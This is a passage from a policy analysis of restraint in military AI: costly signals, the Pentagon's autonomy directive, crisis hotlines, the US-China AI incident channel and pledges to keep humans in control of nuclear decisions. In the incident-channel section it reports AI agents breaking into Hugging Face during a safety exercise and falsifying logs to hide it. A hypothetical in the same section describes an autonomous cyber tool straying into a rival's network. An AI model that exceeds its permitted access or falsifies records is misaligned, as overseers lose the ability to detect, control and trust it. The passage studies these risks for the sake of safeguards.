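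Unilateral restraint has also failed outright. President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969 and signed a treaty banning them in 1972, after which the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda and continued to test, and Gorbachev resumed testing in February 1987. The first effort failed largely because a biological weapons programme is easy to hide. The second failed because the American government wanted to keep testing, even though it could easily see that the Soviet Union had paused.

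### What would make an AI pledge credible

A government can follow Osgood's procedure with military AI by publishing a weapons policy, adopting stricter testing rules or promising not to automate a particular function. Rivals will want to know whether it means what it says. It can show them with a costly signal, a step that a government without the stated intention would find too burdensome to take. The step must be more burdensome for a bluffing government than for a sincere one, not merely burdensome.

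*Decoding Intentions* (Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, 2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this idea to AI. It distinguishes four ways a signal can be costly. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Sunk costs come at the start and cannot be recovered. Instalment costs continue for as long as the policy does. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the government can recover them later.

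A published weapons policy works mostly by tying the government's hands, which depends on someone noticing a breach and penalizing the government for it, so vague wording weakens the policy. A promise not to automate a function can be much clearer, but a rival may be unable to see the software, which means a low q in the worked example. The government also gives up nothing by making such a promise if it never wanted the automation, which may be true of pledges to keep people in control of nuclear launches.

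Testing rules signal restraint more convincingly if the government has to fund evaluators and test ranges and accept delays year after year. Some of this spending is visible in budgets, and a state planning to rush weapons into service would find the delays especially hard to accept. Careful testing also produces weapons that work better, which offsets part of the burden. This makes it easier to win domestic support for the rules, but it also means a rival cannot be sure they reflect restraint.

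Recent American spending sends the opposite signal. The Pentagon asked to cut the budget of its main weapons-testing office by two-thirds for 2027, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found similar neglect of the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI. The division that teaches them had filled only three of its ten approved posts by February. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the department's 300-odd AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department,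 and some were at an early stage, but a rival that read the report would have reason to discount the published principles.

Sunk costs are harder to arrange with software. A government could build a class of armed drones with a physical lock that only an operator can release, and let foreign officers examine it. Removing the locks later would take time and might be visible, but the officers still could not know whether every drone had one.

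### Whether Directive 3000.09 still stands

The best-known national policy of this kind is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, and as of March 2026 it was last revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some defensive systems and lets the deputy secretary waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

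The directive is a narrow form of restraint. The Pentagon agreed to slow itself down with reviews and tests that no treaty required, but it did not ban autonomous weapons. Secrecy has always weakened the directive's value as a signal. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials would not say which weapons had gone through the review. A foreign government can read the rule but cannot tell whether the Pentagon has ever used it to reject a weapon.

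The 2023 directive appears to be still in force, but its future is uncertain. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September. Almost two weeks later, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the current rule, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement.

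An update could strengthen or weaken restraint. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their own judgment (Gallego (2026)). *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends that the definition of an autonomous weapon include software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, which would bring more systems under review. But it also urges American forces to start experimenting with autonomy now, because it predicts that whoever builds such software first will gain an advantage comparable to that of the first nuclear power.

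Other policies can also change while the directive stays in place. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that fast wars may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements may be true, since the passage concerns future systems. But when Beijing assesses the public 2023 directive, it would now have to take the unpublished 2026 doctrine into account.

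A statute would bind the government more firmly, because Hegseth's waiver board could not override it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, approved in June, would put the directive's reviews into law. It would also require ways for an operator to stop a weapon, records of how the weapon selected its targets, and a central register of failures and near misses, the Arms Control Association reports. The same bill directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposes a command for autonomous systems.

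Even a law needs money and staff to carry it out. Federal law requires the Pentagon to run a centre for protecting civilians in war. But an inspector general's review in May found that staff working on civilian harm had left or moved to other jobs, funding for a data platform had ended and a senior committee had stopped meeting, Military Times reports. Meanwhile, preparations for the Autonomous Warfare Command have continued. According to Vincent, a memo of 30 November set 7 January 2027 as the deadline for nominating its first permanent commander, and said that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation.

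### Was 1991 a special case?

Critics of unilateral restraint argue, with considerable justification, that the 1991 initiatives worked only because the Soviet Union was failing. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, the Soviet republics were breaking away, and Bush feared that nobody would control the thousands of warheads scattered among them. Gorbachev needed to save money and also wanted the weapons back in safe storage. Because both leaders wanted the same result, they faced a much easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma.

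Bush also gave up weapons he no longer needed. After German reunification, American nuclear artillery in Germany could hit little except Germany and its newly friendly neighbours. His announcement was therefore fairly weak evidence of his intentions, and it worked largely because Gorbachev needed little convincing.

Soviet weakness cannot explain the other cases, though. The Soviet Union was confident and growing when it observed the test moratorium for almost three years, and it was still a formidable rival when Khrushchev answered Kennedy in 1963. It was already in economic trouble in 1985, yet Gorbachev's pause in testing failed because Reagan did not want to match it. In every successful case, both sides could tolerate giving something up, and each had its own reasons for wanting the other to do the same.

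Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric nuclear testing is a better model than a large concession, because neither Washington nor Beijing seems ready to give up a large part of its military AI. The pledge was narrow, required little sacrifice and was visible from abroad. In a similar step today, one government could announce that it would keep armed autonomous boats out of a particular strait for six months, invite the other to respond and then decide whether to extend the limit. Satellites and patrol ships could show whether the boats stayed away, but not always whether a boat was autonomous or remotely controlled. The simplest solution would be to keep out all armed uncrewed boats, though the government that moved first would then give up more.

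## Hotlines, notifications and rules for incidents

More cautious analysts would let navies keep armed boats in a strait but have rivals agree on what happens when one rams a frigate, or when a program does something nobody ordered. They think accidents with military AI are bound to happen and that neither Washington nor Beijing will accept real limits soon, so rivals should first use confidence-building measures to make those accidents survivable. Their main evidence is that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several such measures while still building up their arsenals.

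### Three Cold War models

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled handing his telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. The two governments signed the hotline agreement in June 1963 to end such delays.

The hotline was a teleprinter link, not a red telephone, because a leader speaking by phone might mishear something or answer too quickly. It ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiver translated. Each country supplied the tapes that encrypted its own messages, so neither had to show the other its best codes. Operators tested the line every hour.

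Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were on their way to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war. The hotline probably helped, though nobody can show that it prevented a wider conflict. A country that lost control of an AI system would need to send a similar message.

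In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. The destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. Leaders can't write to each other every time two ships get too close, so the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 gave captains rules to follow. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, shine searchlights at their bridges or launch objects towards them. They must use agreed signals, and both governments must give three to five days' notice of activities that endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from the two navies meet every year to go over what went wrong.

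Those meetings let admirals handle a near miss as a professional matter without involving foreign ministers. Sean Lynn-Jones (1985), in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, credited the agreement with reducing serious incidents. Better political relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the improvement, but the meetings continued through the hostility of the early 1980s. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the two navies crowded more than 100 ships into the Mediterranean without a serious clash.

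Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Their staff exchange messages in fixed formats around the clock. From 1988 these included at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, with the launch and impact areas. New START alone produced more than 25,000 notifications. A duty officer fills in a form, and a colleague in the other capital translates it and passes it on; neither negotiates. This routine keeps the link working and gives the staff practice for urgent messages.

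In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, as War on the Rocks describes. On 31 October 2016 President Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. A message can clear up a misunderstanding, but Obama believed the Russian government had acted deliberately.

### Adapting the models to autonomous systems

In 2021 the Center for a New American Security proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, inspired by the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Governments could not simply apply the 1972 text to autonomous boats and drones, because it defines a warship as having a crew under naval discipline and covers only manned aircraft.

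Software also needs more exact rules than people do. The 1972 agreement tells aircraft commanders to use the greatest caution near the other side's ships. An experienced pilot can work out what that means, but a programmer needs distances and speeds. For example, an agreement might require an uncrewed boat to stay 500 metres from foreign warships, to signal before crossing their path and to turn away if one comes closer. But a rival who knows this rule can clear an area of boats by driving at them. Navies therefore have reason to explain how their boats avoid collisions but not when they shoot, which is what a foreign captain most needs to know.

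CNAS also suggested marking autonomous craft. A special light or radio signal could show a nearby crew that nobody is aboard and that a warning shot may not have the usual effect. Marking could also calm a crisis, because leaders treat the loss of a machine differently from the loss of a crew. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he said might kill 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But a rival may be more willing to attack or seize a marked craft for the same reason. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. A navy could also mark a remotely controlled boat as autonomous, ram another vessel with it and blame the software.

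Notice of tests and exercises would be easier to agree on. Under the Vienna Document, European states, the United States and Canada give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops. An AI version might require notice of exercises with more than, say, 50 uncrewed craft, including the dates, the area and whether the craft carry live weapons. A government could provide this without revealing anything about its software, and a rival could check much of it by satellite. China has occasionally given notice of tests without a treaty, as when it warned the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

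### The Brookings and Fudan proposals

Accidents may be even harder to tell from attacks in a computer network than at sea. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for addressing this problem. Both took part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. The dialogue's work helps inform official discussions, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

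Sisson argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the other government had ordered the attack. Jiang also wants to stop AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and to protect energy, finance and healthcare. He asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two governments could otherwise use the same words for very different amounts of automation.

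Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive AI will respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country will mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. With a hotline, the first country could say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Being able to say it is still investigating may be the most useful, since in the first few minutes it often won't know what happened.

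The hotline should be easier for the two governments to accept than the limits on cyberattacks, but neither has publicly endorsed any of the proposals. They also assign responsibility for AI differently. China's foreign ministry handles it in its arms control department, whereas Washington divides it among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

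The official arrangement dates from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, after which China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Shortly before Xi's return visit in September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. War on the Rocks reports that Bessent wanted relations between the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparent".

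The White House announced the result late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
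| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The texts are so similar that officials must have negotiated them together. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Beijing did not confirm this. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American wording.

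If "super intelligence" in the name means only the most advanced models, a faulty patrol boat might not count as an incident. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define "incident". She also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who insisted that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

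Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports. He also described a direct channel for each country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). His examples suggest he was thinking more of commercial models than of weapons, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon would report its own accidents through this channel.

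Chinese accounts give less detail. A report on Bessent's speech by the state news agency Xinhua mentioned the dialogue but not the alert channel (Shi and Liu, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, 2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not list model testing or human authority among the topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

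It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date. Two days later Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks. The Chinese account of their meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no session of the dialogue or progress on the channel. Officials may have met quietly, or both governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

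The channel has been agreed to but not yet built, and the public statements also do not specify who will staff it, what will trigger an alert or what a government should do when it receives one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noticed the missing threshold for alerts in September, and EconoTimes found the same gap in November.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several specialists' suggestions for how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He thinks each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and would then need technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings would focus the channel on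 serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson wants news of any incident affecting nuclear command to reach both leaders quickly.

Triolo's threshold would catch more accidents but could overwhelm the staff with minor reports. Chan's would produce fewer messages but could miss a program that spends hours in a military network without causing the kind of harm he describes. A separate rule for military networks would probably work better than a single threshold.

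### A cyber tool in the wrong network

Suppose an American military unit uses an autonomous program to hunt for intruders in its own networks. The program follows an intruder's trail to an outside server, breaks in and continues into a Chinese military network. That network mostly handles supplies for missile units, but it also carries some of their orders.

- **Minute 0.** The program enters the Chinese network and starts copying passwords.
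- **Minute 3.** Chinese defenders notice. To them it looks like the first stage of an attack on NC3.
- **Minute 8.** An American operator sees that the program has left its permitted area and orders it to stop.
- **Minute 12.** The operator's commander wants to warn China. Intelligence officers object, because a useful warning would reveal how the program got in.
- **Minute 20.** A message reaches a Chinese duty officer, who has to get it to a senior commander before that commander responds to the intrusion.

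A bare statement that the intrusion was an accident would not achieve much, because an attacker might send one too. Suppose the Chinese commander initially sees a 50 per cent chance that someone ordered the intrusion. He thinks an innocent owner would send such a denial 90 per cent of the time and an attacker 60 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone ordered it is now:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

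If the Americans also send a digital fingerprint of the program, a list of the machines it entered and instructions for removing it, the defenders can check all this against what they have found. An attacker would rarely reveal how he got in, so the commander might expect such a message from 10 per cent of attackers and 70 per cent of innocent owners. The chance that someone ordered the intrusion then falls to 12.5 per cent. The message is a costly signal, convincing for the same reason that the intelligence officers objected to it at minute 12.

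The calculation is less encouraging in a crisis. If the two countries were already close to war over Taiwan, the commander might start out 90 per cent sure that he was under attack. A bare denial would lower that to about 86 per cent and the detailed message to 56 per cent, so he would still think an attack more likely than not. Sisson's rule would make such accidents rarer, but it would also give him more reason to assume that a person had ordered any intrusion that did occur.

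The owner would also probably need more than eight minutes to notice. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it, VOA reports. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A government that took a week to recognise its own program could not warn anyone within minutes, and falsified logs would be poor evidence of innocence. Militaries may monitor their tools more closely than this, but a hotline could help only if they do.

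### Unanswered calls and easy exits

China and the United States already have military crisis lines, but they have worked poorly. During the balloon incident of February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts. The Straits Times reports criticism from Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who blames China's rigid hierarchy. She writes that Chinese officials will not talk until top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

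One reply is that the recipient of an alert only has to read it. In 2023 American officials wanted to talk about China's balloon, and Beijing had little to gain by answering the call, whereas in the cyber example the Americans would be offering information that Chinese defenders badly wanted. This reply fails if the runaway program is Chinese, because a Chinese duty officer would then have to admit a mistake before the leadership had approved the wording. Beijing could solve this by authorising its officers in advance to send a short standard form reporting an unexplained incident, but it has not publicly said it would.

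Confidence-building measures are also easy to leave. In 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document. War on the Rocks says such measures are unlikely to deter aggression but suggests that a breach can provide early warning. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation of Russian troop movements near its border, and Russia did not give one, which lends the idea some support. But American intelligence agencies were already warning of an invasion by then, so Russia's silence added little warning.

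The US-China channel could lapse even more easily, since neither side has published rules for it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal among the strains on the relationship. The Incidents at Sea Agreement survived much worse relations, probably because the officers who ran it had their own ships to protect. A channel run by technical staff might last longer than one that depends on Bessent and the two presidents.

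States' secrecy about AI and the technology's rapid change, which War on the Rocks treats mainly as obstacles to arms control, would also complicate an incident channel. A missile launch is obvious, so both sides know what to report. With AI, officials would have to decide which of many malfunctions matter, and today's definitions might not fit next year's systems. Each report would also reveal something about a weakness to a rival, and Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well both sides protect such information.

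A hotline also helps only if someone sees a reason to check. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly caused a war between the United States and China during the American operation against Iran. An officer who believes such a report has no reason to check with Beijing unless his orders require it.

Advocates of arms control worry instead that governments will treat the talks as an achievement and stop there. War on the Rocks concedes that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, the two governments should at least make the channel work. They could start by sending a practice alert every day and timing the acknowledgement, much as the hotline's operators tested their teleprinters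 every hour.

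## Limits on nuclear decisions by AI and on autonomous weapons

Supporters of agreed limits want governments to go beyond reporting accidents and agree to prohibit some uses of AI. Their two main proposals are that no AI system should decide to use nuclear weapons, and that states should ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Several nuclear powers have accepted some version of the nuclear rule. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years without producing a treaty.

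### Why some weapons limits lasted

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), another CNAS study, draws lessons from more than 40 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. The list comes from Scharre's doctoral thesis. Scharre and Lamberth use the cases to illustrate an argument and do not claim they are representative, so the share that succeeded is weak evidence about the chances of a new limit. The list leaves out weapons that states never tried to limit, which are the majority. It includes tacit restraint, as with neutron bombs, only where it worked, because nobody records an unspoken limit that failed.

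The ratings also need careful interpretation, because Scharre and Lamberth count a limit as successful if it restrains what states do, even if a few break it. By that standard they class the 1972 ban on biological weapons as generally successful, although the Soviet Union kept up its secret programme. A government with only one serious rival would be unlikely to call a ban successful if that rival broke it.

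They attribute the results to whether states want a limit and whether they can keep it. States are more willing to give up a weapon if it has little military value and causes injuries that people find especially horrible. They are more likely to keep the limit if it is clear, armies can obey it during a war, each side can see what the other is doing, and only a few states have to agree. Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, the legal scholars whose work they build on, both consider a weapon's effectiveness the most important factor. Whether a limit is legally binding seems to matter much less. States have broken binding treaties in wartime and kept informal agreements, mostly depending on whether they feared that the enemy would respond in kind.

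The 1995 ban on blinding lasers met most of these conditions. Armies gave up little, because the ban covers only laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and still allows lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. The negotiators also defined the weapon by its purpose. Earlier diplomats had regretted writing narrower technical rules. In 1899 they banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but Germany released gas from canisters in the First World War. Many armies could build blinding lasers today, but none has fielded them.

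The rules on submarines failed because crews could not follow them safely. Maritime law required a warship to warn a merchant ship and get the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to ram or shoot, and Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to open fire. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 restated the rule. At the start of the war in 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey it, but he allowed exceptions within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

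A ban on AI as a whole would fail the test of clarity. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to a late 19th-century promise not to industrialise, which no army could have kept or even defined. They think limits on particular uses are more realistic. They do not rate individual uses, but their conditions suggest roughly the following.

| Condition | Blinding lasers | AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons that attack people |
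|---|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | Small | Small for most governments | Possibly large |
| Clarity of the line | Clear | Clear for the launch decision, unclear for warning and advice | Disputed |
| States that must agree | Most armies | Nine | Dozens, and armed groups would remain outside |
| Can a rival see a breach? | Probably, from the injuries | Hardly ever | Sometimes the weapon, rarely the software |

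Crootof argued in 2015 that the laser ban is a poor precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons, and the last column suggests why. The nuclear rule looks much more promising, although compliance would be hard to check. It also needs agreement from only nine governments, but agreements among a few countries can still fail. The treaties on missile defence and intermediate-range missiles held while two superpowers dominated, then collapsed partly because Washington and Moscow worried about countries that had not signed.

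### The words of the nuclear pledge

The United States, Britain and France made the first joint pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions in July 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping issued a shorter version when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as reported in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which takes note of the 2022 paper and the Lima statement.

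| Date | Who | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons |
| 16 November 2024 | United States, China | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| 1 December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including those with AI |

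Suppose, for example, that a satellite detects a burst of heat over a missile field. Software classifies it as a launch, estimates where the missile is going and ranks possible responses. A president chooses one, officers send the order and crews carry it out.

The 2024 statement clearly covers only the president's choice. The 2022 text could also cover the work of the software and the crews, because the software informs the decision and the crews execute it. That depends on which actions are "critical", and the three governments have not published a list. The 2025 resolution covers the whole system, but the Assembly did not specify how much a person has to do at each step.

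The US statement with China was narrower than the pledge the United States had already made with its allies. The narrower scope may have been necessary to get China's agreement. China had long resisted nuclear talks with the United States, and the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, are not believed to have dealt with nuclear decisions.

### How the nuclear powers voted

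Mexico and several other countries proposed what became resolution 80/23, as NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reported. The full text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), warns that AI could shorten the time for a response, distort the information leaders receive, malfunction or produce false outputs. The resolution, which is not binding, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states abolish nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

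The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained, which implies that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

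No nuclear power voted for the principle, including the four whose pledges the resolution quotes. The UN's summary lists the votes but not the reasons for them. The clearest American explanation concerned a separate resolution on military AI in general, which the US delegation warned might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the American vote on nuclear command as part of the same outlook.

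Britain and France's votes against a text that quotes their own policy are harder to explain. They probably objected to other parts of the resolution rather than to human control itself. It opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is hard to reconcile with British and French reliance on deterrence. It also asks them to publish doctrine and explain to other states how they apply it. Russia may have shared these objections, but the resolution quotes no Russian pledge, so its vote is less reassuring. China's abstention is consistent with accepting the narrow promise it made in Lima but not wanting to extend it.

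India has since accepted the principle for itself. Manish Tewari, a member of its parliament, told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports. He did not say how India would apply this to warning systems or advice. At a meeting in early December, 75 states that support the nuclear ban treaty asked every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons fully under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Indian news service ETV Bharat.

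### What Trump, Xi and Putin put in writing

Before Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, officials from the three countries reportedly considered a limit on AI in NC3. The leaders' declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), contains no such limit. Its four points cover nuclear weapons, United Nations reform, supplies of refined petroleum and the limits of international courts. On nuclear weapons, the leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, but did not mention AI.

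Nothing public shows whether the three leaders rejected a limit, failed to agree on its wording or left it for the dialogue. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, judged that Trump's trip produced few tangible victories.

The next day Scott Bessent described a separate understanding between Trump and Xi, saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said that no major operation should start without a human. A rule covering all military decisions would apply to a single drone strike, but a rule that a human must start major operations would let software choose every target once a general had ordered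 the campaign. Bessent's phrase "decisions that SI makes" is also odd in a promise of human control, because it assumes that the machine decides, with a person involved in some unspecified way.

Bessent's claim that Trump and Xi agreed on human control over military AI is plausible, since China called for human control in September. Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted regulation, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But there is no joint text, and according to Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI*, Bessent did not make clear whether the two sides had agreed on a written mechanism or a date for more talks. Until Beijing confirms the wording, it is safer to treat the claim as an American description of a conversation. The Lima statement is better evidence of what China has accepted, because both governments published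 the same point.

### Did anyone intend to let AI launch nuclear weapons?

Critics can fairly say that the nuclear pledge forbids something no government wanted to do, which makes it weak evidence of restraint. It could also do some harm, because officials may feel free to automate everything that leads up to the final decision if only that decision must stay human. The pledge made in Lima would still allow a president to order a nuclear strike after software had wrongly reported an attack.

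Defenders of the pledge reply that easy promises can lead to harder ones, and some precedents support them. States banned military bases in Antarctica and nuclear weapons on the seabed when few of them wanted either, and both bans have lasted. Scharre and Lamberth also find that limits tend to build on earlier ones. The 1997 ban on landmines probably helped the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and each nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow probably made the next one easier. These cases don't prove that one agreement leads to another, because the same good relations may have produced both.

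The record since 2022 supports the defenders only in part. The pledge has spread to more governments, first China and then India, but not clearly to more functions. The Lima wording was narrower than the 2022 text, and when the General Assembly asked for control over the whole of NC3, no nuclear power voted for it. What Bessent described would extend human involvement to conventional operations, but only if both governments put it in writing. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, similarly describes resolution 80/23 as a cautious step held back by rivalry and uneven commitments.

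A better reason to keep the pledge is that a future leader might want to delegate the decision to software, much as Eisenhower delegated it to his commanders. Ruling this out is easier while nobody is building such a system than after a military depends on one. Scharre and Lamberth make the same point about new weapons in general.

The pledge would be worth much more if governments extended it to early warning. For example, they could promise that no report of a nuclear attack based on AI analysis will reach a leader until people have confirmed it with a second type of sensor. Some governments would have to spend money or accept a delay to do this, so a rival could learn something from the promise. The rule would also be useful to China, which is still building up its warning satellites and radars and can design the rule into them. Governments could also promise that software will not recommend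 a nuclear response without showing the evidence behind the warning. A rival could not check either promise, but the government making it would have its own reason to keep it, since false warnings endanger both sides.

### What states would ban or regulate

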